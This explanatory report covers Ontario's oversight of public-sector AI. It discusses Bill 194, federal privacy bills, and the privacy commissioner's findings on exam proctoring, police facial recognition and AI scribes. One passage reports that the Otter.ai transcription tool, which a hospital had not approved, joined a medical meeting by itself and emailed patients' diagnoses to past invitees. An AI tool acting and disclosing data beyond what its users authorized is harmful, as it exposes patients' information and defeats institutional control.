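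Even with such a principle, the legislature would have to choose the oversight body. Kosseim's office knows privacy law, but errors and discrimination can occur in systems that raise few privacy issues. Ministers, unlike a commissioner, answer to voters, and a second overseer could give institutions conflicting instructions. Kosseim also warned that school boards could face conflicting rules on children's data from the minister and her office, and recommended moving those rules into the existing privacy laws. For AI, she wanted the minister to consult her office before making regulations that affect privacy.

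She also wanted protection for employees who report violations of EDSTA, with fines of up to $5,000 for anyone who retaliates against them. When an institution supervises itself, its employees may be the first to notice a problem. Bill 194 protected whistleblowers under FIPPA, but the IPC pointed out that this would not help municipal or school board staff, or cover breaches of the AI rules.

### Which bodies the rules reach

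Kosseim has asked for binding rules for the province, cities and the wider public sector. EDSTA lets cabinet regulate all of them, but the dispute is over whether cabinet should choose which ones to bind.

Cabinet made its first two regulations under EDSTA in March 2026, both narrow, and they took effect on 1 July. The first, on cyber security, covers many hospitals, colleges and universities, school boards and children's aid societies, but not cities or police services, according to the Government of Ontario's guide, *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act*. The second, on children's data, covers only school boards, although the Act also allows cabinet to include children's aid societies. It requires boards to give notice in plain language when they share a student's digital information with outside software.

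The law firm Hicks Morley noted in its *Human Resources Legislative Update* (2026) that neither regulation deals with AI. The AI sections have been in force since 29 January 2025 under the Government of Ontario's *Order in Council 361/2025* (2025). Yet on 9 September 2026 the OECD analyst was describing what the Act would achieve "if regulations are approved". At that point, nearly two years after the legislature passed Bill 194, its AI sections imposed no duties.

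Public bodies still have duties under existing privacy and human rights law. Beyond those duties, Parsons advised organizations in April 2026 to follow the principles that privacy commissioners had already published. Lexpert's *Ontario privacy commissioner asks province to fill legislative gaps* reports that Kosseim's office has kept asking the province for enforceable regulations and independent oversight of AI.

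### Private companies and federal reform

Kosseim also wants Ontario to pass a privacy law for the private sector. The province consulted on the idea in 2020 and again in 2021, when it published its white paper. In her response, she argued that the province should go ahead with or without federal reform, and that a provincial law could suit Ontario's circumstances and economy, according to her office's news release *Ne laisser aucun Ontarien derrière* ("Leave no Ontarian behind").

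In her comments on the AI framework that June, Kosseim also argued that similar rules on automated decisions in the public and private sectors would make protection more consistent. Public bodies often buy AI from companies or have companies build it, so a single system may pass through both sectors. In the rent subsidy example, the city has to follow MFIPPA, but the vendor that trained the model is a private company.

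Businesses usually object that provincial laws create a patchwork. A company operating across Canada would have to work out which rules apply to which customers and might need several versions of a product. This is a real cost, especially for small firms. But Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia already have private-sector privacy laws, so Ontario would be adding to an existing patchwork. If it copied the main federal definitions and duties, the extra cost could be fairly low. Federal reform would also leave some gaps, because the federal law mainly covers commercial activity. Many of the employees and non-profit organizations that Kosseim mentioned in her 2023 lecture fall outside it.

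In June 2022, the federal government introduced Bill C-27, which combined a new privacy law for businesses with the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). In its submission on Bill 194, Kosseim's office cited AIDA, along with European and American examples, as a model for placing heavier duties on riskier systems. But AIDA had at first left most of its substance to regulations, and the federal government changed its approach after much criticism. The IPC told Ontario to heed this "cautionary tale".

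The House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (INDU) studied the bill. On 12 December 2023 it heard from the privacy commissioners of Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia, the provinces with their own private-sector privacy laws. Kosseim does not appear to have testified or filed a brief. The bill failed in January 2025, when the government ended the parliamentary session. In her keynote that May, Kosseim still described its prospects as unclear. She saw the uncertainty in Ottawa as an opportunity for Ontario to set an example, and said it was time to "put flesh on the bones" of EDSTA.

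Ottawa introduced Bill C-36 on 15 June 2026, its third attempt in six years to replace the federal privacy law for businesses, according to Blakes' *Third Time's the Charm*. The Government of Canada (2026) called the bill a cornerstone of its national AI strategy, but it contains no successor to AIDA. The bill would require companies to explain automated predictions, recommendations and decisions that could have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, according to WeirFoulds' *Bill C-36 and the Future of Canada's Federal Private-Sector Privacy Law*. Companies would also have to describe such systems in general terms in their privacy policies. Penalties could reach 3 percent of a company's global revenue, and the bill was still before Parliament in September, according to Rijo (2026) in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*.

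Bill C-36 would also move enforcement from the federal privacy commissioner to a new Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission. Commissioner Dufresne (2026) called the bill a "pivotal step" for privacy in *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada on Bill C-36*. Many Canadian privacy experts were concerned about the transfer, according to a Law Bytes podcast episode with a former British Columbia commissioner, *David Loukidelis on Why Stripping Privacy Enforcement from Canada's Privacy Commissioner*.

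Kosseim does not appear to have commented publicly on Bill C-36. She may well share the experts' concern, since in 2024 she cited Bill C-27 to Ontario's legislators as an example of a law that gave a privacy commissioner oversight of automated decisions. Bill C-36 covers businesses, so the province would still have to make the rules for AI in Ontario's ministries, cities and police services.

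## Exam proctoring, police facial recognition and AI note-taking in health care

Kosseim calls for new AI rules partly because she says Ontario's existing laws are not enough. Her office has applied those laws to AI in universities, police services and health care, and that work partly supports her claim. Privacy law already covers much of what went wrong, but it does less to address bias or whether an institution should use a system at all.

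### Exam proctoring at McMaster University

In January 2021, a student at McMaster University complained to the IPC about software that monitored students during online exams. The student did not want the university to know who had complained, so the IPC opened an investigation on its own initiative. Kosseim signed the resulting report, the IPC's *Privacy Complaint PI21-00001* (2024), on 28 February 2024.

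McMaster used two programs from the company Respondus. LockDown Browser stops students from searching the web, opening files or copying text during an exam, and collects little more than a name and course number. Respondus Monitor captures the student's photo identification and records audio and video through the webcam, often in the student's home. An algorithm tracks facial expression, posture, gaze and speech, compares them with other recordings, and flags behaviour that might indicate cheating. The instructor sees the flags but needs permission from the university's Academic Integrity Office to view the recording. Since 2020, staff had reviewed recordings in two cases, and McMaster had charged the students in both with misconduct.

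Kosseim first asked whether McMaster had authority to collect this information. FIPPA allows collection if a statute expressly authorizes it, if it is for law enforcement, or if it is necessary to properly administer a lawful activity. McMaster's governing statute lets it hold exams but does not mention students' personal information, so the university had to show necessity. Under the strict standard the Ontario Court of Appeal set in 2007, information that is merely helpful is not necessary, and an institution that can achieve its purpose another way must do so.

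Kosseim found that both programs met the standard. Monitor needed the identification, biometric data and recordings to identify students, flag their behaviour and let an instructor check the flags. She called this information "technically necessary" and concluded that collecting it was lawful "under current law", even after in-person exams resumed.

Her reasoning concerns what the software needs to work, a test that any surveillance tool could pass if it collects only what it uses. She did not decide whether McMaster still needed the tool once the university could supervise exams in person, although she accepted that it might have legitimate reasons to keep using it. The court's requirement to choose another route might have supported a stricter reading of the law, under which some of the later use could have been unlawful without a new statute. The gap she found in the law therefore results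 partly from how she interpreted it.

McMaster did worse on the other legal requirements. FIPPA requires an institution to tell people its legal authority for collecting their information, what it will use the information for and whom they can ask about it. McMaster's notice was inadequate because these details were spread over several web pages. It had also left out a telephone number, which McMaster added during the investigation.

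FIPPA generally allows an institution to use personal information only for the purpose for which it was collected, or for one that the person would reasonably expect. Checking for cheating was allowed, but Respondus also took random samples of the recordings to improve its product, and its terms let it share them with outside researchers. The company removed names and treated the samples as anonymous. Kosseim found that a recording can identify a student even without a name, and that students would not expect a vendor to use their exams for its own commercial purposes. They had no way to refuse, so this use broke the law. Respondus had said publicly that it did not use data from the European Union or California this way, which suggested that it could exempt Ontario's students too.

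The last test was security. McMaster had no separate contract for Monitor and relied on Respondus's standard terms. Those terms covered encryption, breaches and audits but did not protect the recordings adequately. They also did not require Respondus to tell McMaster if authorities forced it to hand over a student's information.

Kosseim's first six recommendations dealt mainly with these failings. She recommended that McMaster publish one clear notice, have Respondus delete the data at least once a year, and get the company's written promise to stop using recordings for its own purposes without consent. If Respondus did not promptly give that promise and act on it, the university should stop using Monitor until it had a better contract.

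In her seventh recommendation, she went further and asked McMaster to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, consult students from marginalized groups, check that Respondus had obtained its training data lawfully, and give students an informal way to dispute a flag. She also wanted every student to be able to choose an in-person exam. McMaster already offered human proctoring over Zoom to students with a registered accommodation, and 34 used it in 2020–21.

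FIPPA did not clearly require these additional steps. Kosseim cited research suggesting that proctoring software flags people with darker skin more often, and concerns that it may mistake a disabled student's involuntary movements for cheating. She wrote that she had no mandate to make findings under human rights law, that Respondus itself was outside her jurisdiction, and that no law or binding policy specifically governed AI in Ontario's public sector.

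McMaster agreed to use the federal government's tool for algorithmic impact assessments. But in reply to a draft of the report, it claimed "complete autonomy, authority, and discretion" to use online proctoring for efficiency and commercial viability, "irrespective of necessity". Kosseim said this troubled her and that FIPPA's necessity test still applied. She asked McMaster to report back within six months, but neither she nor the university appears to have published what it did.

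Jaime Cardy, a lawyer at Dentons, thought the report would be useful to other organizations because those adopting AI to process personal information were "working in a vacuum" (Cardy (2024), in *Ontario Privacy Commissioner Outlines Privacy-protective Steps for Use of AI*). But the report's findings are about one product at one university, and Kosseim noted that other proctoring software would need its own analysis.

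### Police searches of mugshot databases

A month before the McMaster report, Kosseim's office, the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario (IPC), published guidance for police, *Facial Recognition and Mugshot Databases* (2024). It sets out what the IPC expects and explains in detail where the IPC thinks the law is unclear. The guidance is not evidence that any force broke the law, and it does not bind the IPC's own tribunal if someone later complains.

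A search starts with a probe image, such as a still from a shop's security camera. Software converts measurements of the face, such as the width of the nose and the distance between the eyes, into a numerical "faceprint". It compares this with the faceprints of people in the mugshot database and gives each pair a similarity score. Police then see a list of candidates whose scores reach a set threshold. A lower threshold returns more true matches but also more false ones.

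Even a small error rate matters in a large database. If the software wrongly matched one in every 100,000 pairs of different people's faces, a search of a million mugshots would return an average of ten innocent people, whether or not the right person was in the database.

The IPC also warned that errors can come from poor lighting, low resolution, partly hidden faces and photographs more than five years old. It advised police not to search with artists' sketches or pictures of lookalikes. Research has found that the software misidentifies women and racialized people more often. The database can also cause unfairness, even if the software is equally accurate for everyone. If police have arrested members of one group too often, more of that group's faces are available to match.

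The IPC considered a faceprint to be new personal information, separate from the photograph. The federal Identification of Criminals Act lets police photograph people charged with serious crimes, but it does not mention facial recognition. As of January 2024, no court or tribunal had ruled on whether these programs were lawful. The IPC told police to document their legal authority before starting a program and to narrow it if they found gaps in that authority.

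Few statutory rules limit how long police can keep mugshots, so the decision is mostly up to the boards that oversee police services. The IPC asked forces to purge three kinds of record every year: those of people who were never convicted, those for less serious offences, and youth records whose access period had expired. Forces that already had a system were to begin within a year. The IPC also said police should not save probe images automatically after a search, and should destroy unmatched ones within 30 days of closing the investigation, unless the law or the administration of justice requires keeping them.

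A trained operator should review every result, be able to overrule the software and record the decision. Investigators should treat a match only as a lead, not as proof of identity. The IPC also wanted police to consult the public before launching a system, and to publish their policies, a privacy impact assessment or a summary of it, and any results from accuracy and bias tests. Annual statistics should include the number of searches and the charges and convictions that followed.

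Toronto police were using facial recognition long before this guidance. They ran 2,591 searches between March 2018 and the chief's report to the police board in 2019, according to Biometric Update's *Toronto police using facial recognition as Canadian government ponders rules*. Their database held 1.5 million mugshots and the system had cost $451,718. Ricochet's *Toronto police move to upgrade facial recognition technology, raising concerns* reports that the force has more recently run about 4,000 searches a year. It asked vendors for replacement software that would keep comparing unmatched probe images with newly added mugshots. That would be hard to reconcile with the IPC's advice against saving probe images automatically, although an open investigation could justify keeping some.

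Police in Peel and York, regions west and north of Toronto, launched a shared facial recognition system from the company Idemia on 27 May 2024. They had researched best practices in consultation with the IPC, according to York Regional Police's *Facial recognition tech enhances investigations*. Peel also published two of the documents recommended in the guidance: a directive, in *Use of the Facial Recognition System* (2024), and an assessment, in *Facial Recognition PIA Summary*. This suggests that police pay some attention to the guidance even though it is unenforceable.

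Neighbouring Halton then joined under a $1.18 million contract (ID Tech's *Halton Police Board Awards $1.18M Facial Recognition Contract to IDEMIA*). Its system went live in December 2025. The three forces now share 1.6 million mugshots and tattoo images, and Halton says it will not use the software for real-time surveillance or to identify people in crowds (Biometric Update's *Idemia facial recognition goes live for Canadian regional police service*).

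The IPC had advised police to be especially cautious about joint databases and to consider whether they were necessary and proportionate. Halton Regional Police's *Facial Recognition Technology* explains that criminals cross municipal boundaries and that sharing a database lowers costs. Cross-boundary crime is a relevant reason, but lower costs do not make a search necessary.

It is also unclear how far the forces have followed the advice on purging. York Regional Police's *Facial Recognition Technology* says people may be eligible to have their mugshots destroyed if they ask and meet certain criteria. Someone who was charged but never convicted might not know to ask, which is why the IPC also wants police to purge such records routinely. The figures for searches, images and costs do not show how often a match has sent police to the wrong person, which is more important.

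### AI scribes in health care

AI scribes draft clinical notes from the conversation during an appointment, and some can also write referral letters. The IPC published its guidance, *AI Scribes: Key Considerations for the Health Sector*, on 28 January 2026, according to Deeth Williams Wall's *New Guidance Released on Use of AI Scribes by Health Information Custodians*. A month later, Minutti (2026), an IPC health policy adviser, summarized the guidance in *Artificial Intelligence* for people working in campus mental health.

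The guidance explains providers' binding duties under PHIPA but is not itself binding. Under the guidance, a provider should decide whether it needs an AI scribe before buying one, carry out a privacy impact assessment and put someone in charge of AI governance. It should also check the vendor's safeguards and negotiate a contract that lets both sides meet their legal obligations. PHIPA applies even during a free trial. A provider may consider checks that others have made, such as those behind a government list of approved vendors, but it must still do its own.

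To use an AI scribe, a provider generally needs the patient's consent, because no statute explicitly allows a scribe to collect health information without it. Clinicians also have to check that the notes are accurate, store them securely and let patients see and correct their records. The provider should tell patients about the scribe and keep monitoring how well it works.

The IPC had already dealt with a breach involving a similar tool. On 23 September 2024, doctors at an Ontario hospital held an online meeting about liver patients. Otter.ai, a transcription service that the hospital had not approved, joined the call and recorded it. It then emailed a summary and a link to the transcript to people on the invitation list, disclosing the names, diagnoses and treatment of seven patients.

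The account belonged to a physician who had left the hospital in June 2023. He had used his personal email address for meeting invitations, against hospital policy, and nobody had removed him from the invitation list. When he installed Otter.ai more than a year after leaving, the tool found the meeting in his calendar. In *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach*, Scassa stressed that the tool could join, transcribe and share a meeting without the user's direct intervention.

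The hospital asked everyone to delete the email. Of 65 recipients, 53 confirmed that they had deleted it or never received it, and the other 12 appeared to have left. The hospital notified the five surviving patients in December and reported the breach to the IPC. The IPC's letter of 27 October 2025, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), relies on the hospital's account of events. The hospital had left it to the former physician to ask Otter.ai to delete the data, and he had not replied, so the IPC recommended that the hospital ask Otter.ai itself. The IPC also wanted a host to approve each participant before any online meeting about patients. Most of these measures are ordinary security and would also have kept out a person who still had the link.

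A more serious warning about scribes came from the province's auditor on 12 May 2026. Supply Ontario, the government's purchasing agency, had approved 20 vendors from which health care providers could buy. It had tested each product on two simulated appointments. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reported these results:

| Problem | Approved vendors |
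|---|---|
| Notes named a different drug from the one prescribed | 12 of 20 |
| Notes contained invented information, such as blood tests nobody had mentioned | 9 of 20 |
| Notes missed key mental health details in at least one test | 17 of 20 |
| Vendor submitted no outside security audit or certification | 11 of 20 |
| Vendor submitted no privacy or threat assessment | 5 of 20 |

Every approved product made at least one of these kinds of error in its notes. Accuracy counted for 4 percent of a vendor's score and bias controls for 2 percent, while a presence in Ontario counted for 30 percent. A vendor could score zero for accuracy and still win approval. Supply Ontario asked vendors to describe how they controlled bias but did not ask for test results.

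Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible, replied that the errors had occurred in testing, not in appointments (Canadian HR Reporter, *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*). That is true, but Supply Ontario approved the products after seeing the errors. Will Falk, a health care consultant, objected that the tests were several years old and that newer systems were better (Canadian Healthcare Technology, 2026). The approved list took effect only in April 2025, but AI models have improved greatly even since then, so today's scribes may well make fewer mistakes. The age of the tests is a weaker explanation for the missing security documents. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run*, a group of doctors who use scribes argued that the most significant finding was the agency's reliance on vendors' unverified statements.

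Supply Ontario refused to give more weight to security, accuracy and bias, which it considered adequately covered by its mandatory requirements. But it agreed to set minimum scores in future, require the results of bias tests and review the IPC's guidance on scribes.

### A gap in the law or a failure to apply it

There is a good case that existing law works when institutions follow it. FIPPA was enough for Kosseim to find that Respondus was misusing students' recordings, and PHIPA already required the hospital to protect its patients' information. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a think tank, called the scribes' inaccuracies a manageable risk if buyers are disciplined and people review the notes. New duties might not help much where institutions neglect the ones they have. McMaster completed a privacy impact assessment in 2020 and still accepted terms that let the vendor use its students'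 recordings, so Bill 194's duty to prepare an assessment would not by itself have prevented that.

But existing law often works slowly. The McMaster report came three years after the student complained, and the IPC's letter to the hospital came 13 months after the meeting. Rules requiring institutions to test a system and offer people an alternative before launch could prevent some harm that investigators can only describe afterwards. They could also make Kosseim's seventh recommendation to McMaster enforceable.

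Her claim is strongest for police. They have no clear rule on whether they may create faceprints or how long they may keep most mugshots, so better compliance won't fix the problem. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Next Generation Law* explains that privacy commissioners wrote their national guidance because there was no comprehensive legal framework and it was uncertain whether police use of facial recognition was lawful. Ontario could limit retention and require public reporting, but the Identification of Criminals Act is federal, so only Parliament could amend it to cover facial recognition.

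Accuracy is a stronger reason than privacy for a new AI law covering scribes. PHIPA already covers consent, security and contracts, but a family doctor can do little to test whether a scribe will record the wrong drug. The auditor pointed to England, where the National Health Service has told hospitals and clinicians to use only scribes registered as medical devices. Regulations under EDSTA could improve how public bodies choose these products, but Ontario's clinicians can also buy scribes directly from vendors that the province has never assessed.
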